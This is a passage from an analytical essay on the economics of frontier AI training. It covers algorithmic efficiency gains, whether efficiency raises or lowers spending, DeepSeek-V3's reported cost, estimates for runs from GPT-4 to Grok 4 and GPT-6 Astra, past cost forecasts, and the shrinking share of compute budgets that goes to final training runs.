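Gundlach and colleagues instead tried to trace the gain to particular inventions. They removed modern components from small transformers and measured how much more compute the models then needed. They also compared transformers with LSTMs, the leading type of language model before 2017. They could account for a total gain of about 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023. The switch from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction 3.7, and everything else 2.6.

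The first two gains grow with the size of the run, so the same invention is worth more to a company with a larger budget. In small experiments, all the tested improvements together reduced the compute needed by only a factor of eight. The evidence is fragile, because the largest transformer tested had 29 million parameters and the results for full-size models depend on extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reviews past research and reaches a compatible conclusion, that the largest advances took a lot of compute to develop and test.

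Some of the measured progress may not come from algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared changes in model design since GPT-2 with improvements in public training text between 2019 and 2025. Taken at face value, their small-scale test suggests that better text accounts for most of the progress, though they call that interpretation naive. Another part of the progress comes from distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's abilities with 3% of the training compute. But distillation requires a larger model that has already been trained, so it saves little money for a company trying to build the world's most capable model.

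### When a saving increases the bill

Suppose that a new method makes training ten times more efficient. A company that only wants to reproduce last year's model now pays a tenth of the price. But each dollar also goes ten times as far, so the company may decide to train a much better model. What happens to its budget depends on which change is larger:

new spending ÷ old spending = growth in the amount of training it wants ÷ gain in efficiency

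Suppose a new method cuts the cost of training to a tenth. If a company then wants five times as much training as before, measured by what it would have cost with the old method, its spending halves. If it wants twenty times as much, its spending doubles.

The scaling laws do not determine whether better training methods lead developers to spend less or more. Under Kaplan and colleagues' compute formula, a tenfold gain in compute efficiency at every scale lowers the loss by 11%, but the next dollar then reduces the loss by slightly less than it did before. The case for spending more depends on what the improvement is worth, and a small drop in loss might make a model useful enough for customers to pay for it. The case is also stronger for some methods because they bring larger savings at larger scales.

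Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute not less* gives two reasons to expect higher spending. Better methods make large training runs more rewarding, and cheaper AI can replace other things that companies pay for, above all human labour. This argument is more careful than the many that rely on the Jevons paradox, the claim that people use more of a resource when they use it more efficiently. Economists dispute how often this happens. Better fuel economy, for example, tends to reduce total spending on fuel. As computers became cheaper, US spending on them rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of GDP in 2000, but that share fell after the dot-com crash even though prices kept falling.

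In AI, efficiency and spending have so far risen together. Since 2020, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold per year and the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold per year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. In its essay, Epoch AI says this "flatly" contradicts the idea that efficiency always reduces spending. The trend is a counterexample to that idea, but it doesn't show that efficiency caused the increase in spending. Investors might have spent more if training methods had not improved since 2020.

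InstructGPT is better evidence of a causal link, since ChatGPT was an improved version of it. A method that used very little compute therefore helped raise budgets across the industry by making expensive models useful to ordinary people.

### What DeepSeek-V3 cost

The argument returned in early 2025, when many commentators learned that DeepSeek had trained a leading model for about $5.6 million and predicted that demand for chips would fall. The company's report breaks the figure down as follows:

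| Stage | Chip-hours (NVIDIA H800) | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run, 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Later tuning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The sum covers only these three stages, not staff, data, earlier experiments or failed attempts. If DeepSeek's experiments were typical of the projects that Cottier and colleagues studied, all of its computing would have cost about $12 million (range $7 million to $22 million). The $2 is an assumed rental price. Buying DeepSeek's 2,048 chips would have cost $63 million at the roughly $31,000 per chip estimated for GPT-4's hardware. The three-stage sum also excludes R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3 and that attracted most of the attention.

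DeepSeek's reported figure of 2.8 million chip-hours is believable, since *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicts 2.5 million from ordinary scaling formulas. The rule of six, applied to the active parameters, gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about ten times GPT-3's compute. GPT-3 still took more chip-hours, 3.55 million, because each of DeepSeek's chips did about 14 times as much computation per hour. Much of the low price therefore came from better hardware.

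DeepSeek's $5.6 million is best compared with the cost of another model's final training run at cloud prices, such as the $4.3 million estimated for GPT-3. Comparing it with a rival's entire budget makes DeepSeek look far more unusual than it was. Still, Epoch AI says the model matched or exceeded Meta's Llama 3 405B with about a tenth of the compute of comparable models, and describes this as one more example of a long trend toward greater efficiency. But Meta had released Llama 3 405B only about five months earlier, and at Epoch AI's average of threefold per year, five months of progress should have reduced the compute needed by less than twofold. DeepSeek was ahead of the trend, or Llama used an unusually large amount of compute for its abilities.

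Demand for AI chips grew despite predictions that it would fall. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, while performance per dollar has improved by about 49% per year. These rates imply that spending on chips rose by roughly 70% per year.

### Efficiency and the slow start

The Chinchilla result came too late to explain the pause of 2020 and 2021. Developers following the best formula available in those years would have built larger models, and no company is known to have postponed a large run because it expected a better training method. Budgets grew after the Chinchilla method became public, whereas they should have shrunk if developers had treated efficiency as a substitute for money.

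Efficiency gains better explain why spending did not rise faster at companies that only wanted to match GPT-3. If efficiency triples each year, waiting two years cuts the required compute to a ninth, in addition to the savings Meta made with OPT-175B by using newer chips and free software. Companies that wanted to lead the field did not have this reason to wait.

The older scaling law may also have made a very large run look less attractive than it should have. Here is how each law would have spent a hundred times GPT-3's compute, with 20 bytes of memory per parameter during training:

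| | Parameters | Tokens | Memory for one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.5 terabytes |
| Hundredfold run, Kaplan and colleagues | 5.0 trillion | 1.0 trillion | 100 terabytes |
| Hundredfold run, Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.5 trillion | 10 trillion | 10 terabytes |

A training plan drawn up in 2020 would probably have looked something like the middle row, with a model that needed almost thirty times as much storage as GPT-3 and cost almost thirty times as much to run for each customer. No published budget discussion shows that this deterred anyone. By 2022, the same budget could train a model a tenth of that size, which would be cheaper to run and probably more capable, but the developer would need ten times as much text.

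## How much has a frontier training run cost since ChatGPT?

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the estimated cost of the most expensive known training run has risen about twelvefold, from $40 million for GPT-4 to $490 million for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Other companies may have spent more since, but the developers of the leading 2026 models have not disclosed their training costs.

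### The estimates, model by model

Most public figures are either amortized costs from Cottier and colleagues or cloud-price costs from Stanford's AI Index. Visual Capitalist's *Charted* reproduces the index's 2025 estimates. The table lists the two kinds of cost separately.

| Model | Released | Amortized cost | Cloud-price cost | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | $40 million | $79 million | OpenAI has not published the compute; amortized costs are good to a factor of 3–4 |
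| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | $30 million | $192 million | Google's chips had no purchase price |
| Mistral Large (Mistral) | 2024 | – | $41 million | One method only |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | about $54 million | $170 million | Amortized figure worked out from a press comparison |
| Grok-2 (xAI) | 2024 | – | $107 million | One method only |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | – | – | No official figure |
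| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | – | – | Not disclosed; less compute than Grok 4 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | $490 million | $490 million | Chip-hours inferred from vague company statements |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 2026 | – | – | No published estimate |

It is reasonably safe to compare costs within a column, but not across columns. Gemini Ultra cost less than GPT-4 by the amortized method but more than twice as much at cloud prices. Comparing GPT-4's amortized cost of $40 million with Gemini Ultra's $192 million at cloud prices would show an almost fivefold increase in nine months, mostly because of the price put on Google's chips.

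OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put GPT-4's cost at "more than" $100 million, according to *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* (Meyer, 2024). He did not say what that included. Cottier and colleagues estimate $90 million for the hardware used in all of GPT-4's development, so the two figures agree if Altman's included experiments and staff.

The amortized figure for Llama 3.1 has the weakest support in its column. Ukrainska Pravda's *Training the Grok 4 AI cost $490 million* gives Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 as nine times the cost of "Llama 3". That implies about $54 million for Llama 3, but the article doesn't specify the version. It is most likely the 405-billion-parameter model, which was by far the largest. Meta's records also make $54 million plausible, since 54 days of training took 21 million H100-hours, worth about $42 million at $2 an hour, and the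 full run was longer. The AI Index's estimate of $170 million requires a much higher hourly price.

Tom's Hardware suggested that Grok 3 could have cost $1 billion or more to train. It seems to have multiplied Grok-2's $107 million by ten because xAI claimed to have used ten times as many GPUs. The figure is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's later estimate for Grok 4, which is half as high even though it assumes that xAI scaled up training from Grok 3.

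OpenAI has not disclosed the cost of GPT-4.5. As part of a wider estimate of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI priced the final training runs of the models the company released between April 2024 and March 2025, including GPT-4.5. It used cloud prices because OpenAI owned hardly any chips in 2024, so those estimates belong in the cloud-price column. If Grok 4 is the largest known run, GPT-4.5 does not hold the record for compute.

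### How solid is the figure for Grok 4?

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. It calculated the cost by multiplying the hours by a rental price of $1.90 to $2.20 per hour. It got the same figure by adding the value the chips lost during the run to the power bill, which was around $40 million for 310 gigawatt-hours.

This agreement is unusual, because cloud-price estimates were about twice as high as amortized ones in the study by Cottier and colleagues, but we can check it with their formulas. An H100 cost about $28,000 in 2024, or about $56,000 with their usual allowances for the server and network. At that price, 246 million chip-hours would use up $510 million of the chips' value if they were new when training began, or $370 million if they were a year old. Electricity brings the total to between $410 million and $550 million, so Grok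 4's $490 million can be compared with GPT-4's $40 million. The agreement also means that by 2025 renting an H100 cost about as much per hour as the chip lost in value.

The number of hours is much less certain than the price. Both methods use the same figure of 246 million hours, so their agreement doesn't support that number. Epoch AI estimated it from what was known about Grok 3 and assumptions about how far xAI had scaled up, and warns that xAI's statements are often vague.

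To perform 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 246 million chip-hours, each chip would have to average 565 trillion operations a second, which is 57% of an H100's maximum in 16-bit arithmetic. The A100 runs of 2021 and 2022 reached only 27% to 39%, excluding repeated work. xAI may have used faster 8-bit arithmetic for part of the run, or the compute estimate may be too high. But if the estimate is right and utilization was nearer 35%, the run took about 400 million chip-hours and cost about $800 million.

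Uncertainty of this size is normal for closed models. Epoch AI's database documentation, *Data on AI Models*, describes records of training compute as accurate to within a factor of three if they are labelled "confident", ten if "likely" and thirty if "speculative".

Few cost figures are available for 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the three models with the highest scores on its capabilities index in September 2026 were GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. None has a published cost. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the highest cost estimate in Epoch AI's database month by month. In July 2026 it was roughly ten times GPT-4's cost in constant dollars, about the same as when Grok 4 set it a year earlier. A flat line can mean that spending on the largest run has stalled, or only that companies have stopped giving outsiders enough information to estimate it.

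### Why the growth rates differ

Published growth rates for the cost of a training run range from 2.4-fold to 3.5-fold per year, a difference that compounds quickly. The last column of the next table shows what a run would cost in January 2027 at each rate, starting from $40 million in March 2023.

| Growth per year (90% interval) | What it covers | Method | $40 million becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
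| 2.4× (2.0–2.9) | 41 frontier models, 2016–2023 | Amortized | $1.1 billion |
| 2.5× (2.1–3.1) | 36 of the same period | Cloud price | $1.3 billion |
| 2.5× (2.1–3.0) | 40 of the same period | Acquisition | $1.3 billion |
| 3.0× (2.4–3.7) | 22 models not trained on Google's chips | Amortized | $2.6 billion |
| About 3× | Epoch AI's director, early 2024 | Compute growth divided by efficiency growth | $2.6 billion |
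| 3.5× | Epoch AI's dashboard, November 2026 | Not stated | $4.7 billion |

Cottier and colleagues found no significant difference between the growth rates of amortized and cloud-price costs, even though the individual costs differ by a factor of two. Doubling every cost would not change the growth rate.

The choice of models matters more. Leaving out those trained on Google's chips raises the rate from 2.4 to 3.0 (the paper's text has 2.9), a statistically significant difference. The remaining models also lie closer to the line, with an R² of 0.77 instead of 0.58. Google's runs look cheap when the chips are valued near their manufacturing cost, and several of them, such as PaLM, come late in the series, so they pull down the end of the line. The 3.0 figure is better for estimating what a company that buys its chips from NVIDIA must pay. However, dropping Google leaves a sample of 22 models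 that excludes one of the field's biggest spenders.

The study also stops at the end of 2023, before Llama 3.1 and every Grok model in the table. In September 2025, Epoch AI's database page still listed growth of 2.4-fold per year, which means doubling every nine and a half months, under a headline about costs doubling every eight months. Doubling that quickly would be 2.8-fold growth per year, which better fits the sample without Google's chips.

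On its November 2026 dashboard, Epoch AI reports that training costs are growing 3.5-fold per year, but gives no period, sample or method. Its compute figure on the same page comes from the top five language models since 2020, so the cost figure may cover the same group. The cost of record runs has grown more slowly, from $1.9 million for GPT-3 to $490 million for Grok 4. That is a factor of about 260 in just over five years, or 3.0-fold per year. At 3.5-fold per year from the same start, a record run would have cost about $1.1 billion by July 2025.

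Both could still be right. GPT-3 was far larger than its contemporaries, so a line fitted to the top five models starts well below it and has to climb more steeply to reach the same level in 2025. A rate calculated from only two end points can also mislead. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, the record amortized cost grew 2.9-fold per year. No higher figure was published in the following year. If we count up to July 2026 and assume that nobody had passed Grok 4 by then, the rate falls by more than a quarter, to about 2.1-fold per year.

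### The $1 billion and $10 billion forecasts

Cottier and colleagues projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027, based on GPT-4's cost of $40 million in March 2023 and their estimated growth of 2.4-fold a year. They added that it might happen sooner, because their estimates could be too low.

For a while, the record seemed on course to pass $1 billion in time. The trend implies about $305 million for July 2025, and Grok 4, at $490 million, was 60% above that. Had the record kept growing 2.4-fold per year from Grok 4, it would have passed $1 billion in the spring of 2026. But in the autumn of 2026, with only weeks left in the forecast period, the highest published estimate was still about half the forecast. A factor of two is within the error that Cottier and colleagues allow for any single amortized cost, and one of the undisclosed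 2026 models may well have cost more than $1 billion. The forecast was therefore roughly right in scale, though no public case confirms it.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expected much higher costs much sooner. Meyer reports that in August 2023 Amodei predicted models costing over $1 billion in 2024 and said that "by 2025 we may have a $10 billion model". Cottier and colleagues report that in April 2024 he expected companies to spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year and up to $10 billion within the next two years.

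| Forecast | Highest published estimate by then | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei: $1 billion in 2024 | $192 million (Gemini 1.0 Ultra, cloud price) | About 5-fold |
| Amodei: $10 billion by 2025 | $490 million (Grok 4) | About 20-fold |
| Amodei: up to $10 billion by 2026 | $490 million (Grok 4) | About 20-fold |
| Cottier and colleagues: $1 billion by the start of 2027 | $490 million (Grok 4) | About 2-fold, deadline still ahead |

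The comparison in the first row is a little harsh, because companies could have spent the money in 2024 on models that they released in 2025. Even so, the largest known run of 2025 cost only about half of what Amodei expected for 2024. His two sets of remarks also imply different growth rates. Going from $1 billion in 2024 to $10 billion in 2025 is a tenfold rise in one year, far faster than any growth recorded since GPT-3. The same rise over two years is 3.2-fold per year, which is close to the actual pace. By April 2024, Amodei had the growth rate about right, but his starting level was too high.

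Amodei may have meant the purchase price of the machine, however. Cottier and colleagues take him to mean an amortized cost, and talk of spending a billion dollars on a single run suggests that, but chief executives also quote the price of clusters. According to Ukrainska Pravda, xAI's Colossus, which trained Grok 4, contains more than 200,000 NVIDIA chips. At $28,000 each, 200,000 chips would cost $5.6 billion, or about $11 billion with servers and networking at the ratios used above. Pilz and colleagues likewise put the hardware of the leading machines at billions of dollars. If Amodei meant the purchase price, $10 billion by 2025 was a good forecast, but $1 billion in 2024 predicted little, because GPT-4's hardware had already cost about $800 million.

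Including the cost of experiments would also narrow the gap. Multiplying Grok 4's $490 million by Cottier and colleagues' median factor of 2.2 for a whole project gives about $1.1 billion of computing, and their range of 1.2 to 4 gives $590 million to $2 billion. By that definition, a $1 billion model probably existed by mid-2025, but nobody has shown that a $10 billion one did.

### How much of the growth in compute is money?

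Compute can grow because companies spend more or because each dollar buys more:

growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in compute per dollar

According to the dashboard, training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. Spending has grown 3.5-fold a year and performance per dollar 1.49-fold. Multiplying these two gives 5.2, close to the fivefold growth in compute. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for a little over three quarters of that growth and better hardware for the rest.

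The close match is weaker evidence than it seems, because Epoch AI may have calculated the 3.5 figure for cost growth by dividing the growth in compute by the gain in efficiency. If so, multiplying the 3.5 by the efficiency gain has to give back the growth in compute. Epoch AI has calculated a cost trend this way before. In 2024 its director, Jaime Sevilla, told Meyer that costs were roughly tripling each year because a 1.3-fold gain in efficiency partly offset a fourfold growth in compute.

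The periods don't match either, since the figure of 1.49 covers only 2023 to 2025. Epoch AI calculated it from the quarterly sales and prices of 24 kinds of chip, weighting each by what buyers spent on it, with a 90% interval of 1.36 to 1.66. Performance per dollar improved by only 6% per year until the middle of 2024, while most buyers were taking H100s, and then roughly doubled per year as NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, took over. Because growth was so uneven, the figure is a poor guide to the years before 2023.

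*Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) gives a lower rate for those years, and Cottier and colleagues assume about 38% in their depreciation formula. At 30%, fivefold growth in compute requires spending to grow 3.8-fold. The rate also depends on the number format chips use. The 38% is for 32-bit operations, and Cottier and colleagues note that improvement would be faster with the move to shorter formats, which let a chip do more operations per second. Epoch AI's newer measure uses a chip's best performance in any format, adjusted for the length of the numbers. By that measure, NVIDIA's GB300 of 2025 is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 of 2016. That is 1.49-fold per year over nine years, the same as the recent trend, although a comparison of two chips is weak evidence.

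Actual training runs give another check on compute per dollar. GPT-4 used 67 times as much compute as GPT-3 and cost about 21 times as much, so compute per dollar improved about 1.5-fold per year. Grok 4 used about 24 times as much compute as GPT-4 and cost 12 times as much, an improvement of 1.3-fold per year. The slower gain makes sense because xAI used mostly H100s, and the large improvement in compute per dollar came with Blackwell. A run on Blackwell chips should show a bigger gain.

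These prices are also for chips running constantly at their theoretical maximum speed, and they exclude servers and networks. Google's and Amazon's own chips are priced at roughly what the two companies pay manufacturers, so they look like better value than they would be for an outside customer.

A company can spend more on training by using more chips or by running the same chips for longer. According to Epoch AI, the purchase price of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every 13 months and their performance every nine, so performance grew about 2.5-fold per year, while training compute grew about fivefold. Longer runs explain part of the difference, since Cottier and colleagues cite a trend of 1.2-fold growth per year in training time. The remaining factor of about 1.7 must come from better use of the chips, shorter number formats, or differences between the sets of machines and models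 being compared.

### Chip sales after ChatGPT

The clearest change after ChatGPT was that companies bought more chips. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold per quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024.

The sixfold surge was almost entirely one product. Epoch AI's sales data convert every chip into the number of H100s with the same computing power. In the last quarter of 2022, the listed sales add up to about 91,000 H100-equivalents. A year later they come to about 534,000, and H100s account for 88% of the increase. (The 2022 figure is slightly low because part of a quarter is missing for Google's chips.) NVIDIA had begun shipping the H100 just before ChatGPT appeared, so some of the surge would have happened anyway as buyers moved to a faster chip. But buyers usually replace old chips without multiplying their spending,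 and in 2023 they multiplied it. Adding up Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, in 2025 dollars, gives these totals:

| Year | Spending on AI chips | Growth in spending | Gain in performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $39 billion | – | – |
| 2024 | $120 billion | 3.1× | 23% |
| 2025 | $196 billion | 1.6× | 91% |

Spending rose from $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $15.5 billion in the fourth. Growth in spending then halved between 2024 and 2025, but computing power kept rising fast because Blackwell chips provided much more of it per dollar. Epoch AI finds that newly installed computing power, measured in H100-equivalents, was 2.7 times as high in 2025 as in 2024.

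Growth in computing power may have slowed further since, but Epoch AI does not find the slowdown statistically significant. It may reflect a pause before NVIDIA's next generation of chips, Rubin, whose sales had not yet appeared in the company's accounts for the quarter ending in July 2026. Google's supply was not slowing. Broadcom, which produces Google's chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of computing power in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second quarter and almost four times what the whole industry sold in the last quarter of 2023.

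As a result, training runs at GPT-4's scale became common. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10²⁵ FLOP, each of which would cost tens of millions of dollars to train on current hardware. Developers announced about two such models a month during 2024.

The amortized cost of the most expensive training run grew about threefold per year between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and at almost the same rate between GPT-4 and Grok 4, despite the largest investment boom the industry had seen. At cloud prices, growth slowed from 2.8-fold to 2.2-fold per year. Spending on chips tripled in 2024, and companies' computing budgets were growing at least as fast. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic's is rising fourfold per year. But most of the new money went into something other than a bigger single run.

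## Why has the largest run grown more slowly than total AI spending?

The final training run for GPT-4 cost roughly 15% of what OpenAI spent in 2022. Four years later, the run for its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, probably cost several times more, but that was only 1% or 2% of OpenAI's computing budget. The rest pays for experiments, unreleased models, and inference for customers and staff.

### A shrinking share of the budget

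| Year | OpenAI's largest known run | Cost at cloud prices | OpenAI's spending that year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-4 | $79 million | Over $500 million, all costs | About 15% |
| 2024 | GPT-4.5 | About $390 million | $6.8 billion, compute only | 6% |
| 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | $540 million to $1.0 billion | About $50 billion, compute only | 1–2% |

The fall was steeper than the table shows, because the 2022 total includes salaries and other costs as well as compute. The 2026 total is a commitment for the whole year, which Epoch AI describes as roughly three times OpenAI's 2025 compute budget.

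The previous section lists no cost for Astra because neither OpenAI nor Epoch AI has published one. According to a press estimate in Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026), OpenAI trained Astra on 100,000 GPUs in Abilene, Texas, for 90 to 120 days, at an assumed price of $2.50 to $3.50 per GPU-hour. That is 216 to 288 million chip-hours, which at those prices gives the range in the table. The article does not name the estimator, and the calculation assumes that every chip worked on this one run throughout. If the top of the range is right, training one model did cost $1 billion in 2026, at least at cloud prices.

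Companies' computing budgets have grown much faster than the cost of the largest known training run. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At that rate, Anthropic spends the cost of Grok 4's training run every four or five days. The article estimates that spending grows fourfold per year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. At cloud prices, the cost of the largest known run grew 2.2-fold per year from GPT-4 to Grok 4, and between 1.7-fold and 2.1-fold per year from GPT-4 to Astra.

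The size of the gap depends partly on whether training runs are valued at amortized cost or cloud prices. By amortized cost, the record for a single run grew 2.9-fold per year up to Grok 4, almost as fast as OpenAI's budget. Cloud prices give the fairer comparison, since both companies get most of their computing from suppliers and the budgets record what they pay. The choice matters less after Grok 4, because Astra came fourteen months later and cost at most about twice as much, while the two companies' budgets were growing three- or fourfold per year.

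Spending by the whole industry is larger still, but it is a poor measure of spending on training. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* reports that Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft made $230 billion of capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 2.2 times as much as a year earlier. That money also pays for buildings and for computers that serve ordinary cloud customers. Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI computing probably does not go to frontier AI.

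### How OpenAI divided its compute in 2024

The cost of a company's largest run can be written as a chain of shares:

cost of largest run = total compute spending × share for research and development (R&D) × share of R&D in final runs × share of final runs in the largest model

For OpenAI in 2024, this is about $6.8 billion × 74% × 9.6% × 82%, or $390 million. Spending on the largest run can therefore grow more slowly than total spending even if a company spends a constant share on R&D, because it may use more of its R&D budget for experiments or divide the budget among more models.

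The totals come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which journalists later saw. They list $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute "amortized over multiple years". Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI spread the research cost over two years, which implies $2 billion of actual spending in 2024. Since nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates research from training, Epoch AI combined the two into $5 billion of R&D compute.

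Epoch AI counted final runs for models released up to March 2025, to allow for the delay between training and release. For most, it guessed a range of training compute and converted that into dollars. It had better evidence about the machine used for GPT-4.5, including satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona. It assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric midpoints of these ranges give 185 million chip-hours and about $390 million. That leaves about $90 million for everything else, including GPT-4o, the video generator Sora Turbo and the first reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer.

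Final runs remain a small minority of R&D compute under all of the following assumptions. The three ranges for GPT-4.5 each run from the 10th to the 90th percentile. If their errors are independent, GPT-4.5 cost between about $205 million and $750 million, and final runs took between 6% and 17% of R&D compute. Spreading the research cost over four years instead of two would raise R&D compute to $7 billion and lower the central estimate of their share to 7%.

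The investor documents are less reliable because they include projections for the last quarter of 2024. Epoch AI finds them plausible, since OpenAI's revenue of about $3.7 billion and large losses that year are consistent with computing costs of $6 billion or more. The $1.8 billion for inference probably excludes what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

### Is OpenAI typical?

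In January 2026, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares in Hong Kong and had to disclose their R&D compute spending. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared these totals with the estimated cost of the final training runs for the models the two companies had released. They calculated the chip-hours for each final run from its training compute and priced them at cloud rates.

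| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share in final runs | R&D spending per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10.40 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $8.10 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.40 |

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose final run could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, but that figure is too low because the R&D total still includes the research used to develop them.

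The ratios in the last column are well above the range used earlier for development costs, where Cottier and colleagues put a project's total compute at 1.2 to 4 times that of its final run. Their ratio covers the experiments behind one model, while a company's R&D spending also includes basic research, work on later models and models it never releases. Some of the spending goes to synthetic data, which is text or other training material generated by an existing model. None of the three companies has published how much it spends on each of these.

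The ratios also compare spending rather than computation. Chips do less useful work during research because they sit idle between experiments and jobs fail or need debugging. Final runs therefore account for a larger share of computation than of spending.

A company spends this much on exploration because it does not know in advance which methods will work at full size. Companies behind the frontier can copy what the leaders have found, so they should need less exploration and spend a larger share of their R&D budgets on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai does not. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

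### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered version of GPT until GPT-5, released in August 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5's final training run very likely used less compute than that of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

Developers train a model in two stages. Pre-training is the long run on text, and post-training is everything the developer does to the model afterwards. Until recently, developers used about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to use much more reinforcement learning in post-training, which produced the reasoning models. Tripling post-training compute then helped a model at least as much as tripling pre-training compute, at a hundredth of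 the price.

Epoch AI illustrates the saving with a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, the same $2 million of post-training gives the same performance after only $20 million of pre-training, so the total falls from $202 million to $22 million. These are round numbers, and $200 million is about half of what the cluster data imply for GPT-4.5. The tenfold saving is also a rough estimate, because it rests on limited data and varies between benchmarks.

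The new methods let OpenAI make a better model with less compute, but it could have used more by applying them to GPT-4.5 itself or training a smaller model for much longer. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI lacked the time, the chips for experiments and the training problems to do so. Post-training requires a lot of testing, which is slower and more expensive on a large model, and good practice problems, which take time to design and collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since as early as November 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, though Epoch AI is unsure how much that mattered, since OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a small one.

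Outsiders have inferred this account, since OpenAI has not published the compute for GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 or explained its decision. But it fits the budget figures. Epoch AI cites projections that OpenAI's R&D compute spending would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. It thinks that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, even though the final training run was smaller.

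Other developers made similar choices. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models, such as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. The largest runs grew about fivefold per year in the same period but did not always produce the best models. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute but did not clearly beat its competitors.

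### Why the saving could not last

Post-training was cheap to expand because it used so little compute. Tripling it raises the cost of the whole run by about 2% if it takes 1% as much compute as pre-training, but doubles the cost if it takes as much as pre-training. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute grows tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would go from 1% of pre-training compute to matching it in eight months. After that, a developer who wants much more reinforcement learning has to pay for a much larger run.

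Reinforcement learning also costs more per operation than pre-training, because the model spends much of this stage generating its own attempts, which uses the chips less efficiently than processing existing text. Denain and Wu assume a utilization of 15–35% for pre-training and, in their main text, 5–20% for reinforcement learning. At the geometric midpoints of these ranges, each operation costs more than twice as much in reinforcement learning. Their appendix gives 1–10% for reinforcement learning, which would make it about seven times as much. The cost of a run can therefore rise faster than its compute as developers shift towards reinforcement learning.

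In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would need much more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. It said that shortages of good text or of problems to train on might prevent this. It also expected the growth of training compute to return to its earlier trend, though perhaps not for long.

GPT-6 Astra appeared a year later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", which suggests that OpenAI expanded both stages of training. 72news.ru's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra и объявила эру сильного ИИ*, a Russian news report citing Axios, describes the cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs as the largest in OpenAI's history.

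By Infobae's figures, Astra took 17% to 56% more chip-hours than the central estimate for GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 could still have taken more than Astra, because the highest inputs to its estimate give almost 400 million chip-hours. But if OpenAI used Blackwell chips for Astra, as seems likely for a site of that age, each chip-hour also provided more computation than an hour on an H100. Heavy use of reinforcement learning would have reduced the operations per hour, though probably not by enough to cancel both advantages. Epoch AI's prediction about GPT-6 and GPT-4.5 was therefore probably right.

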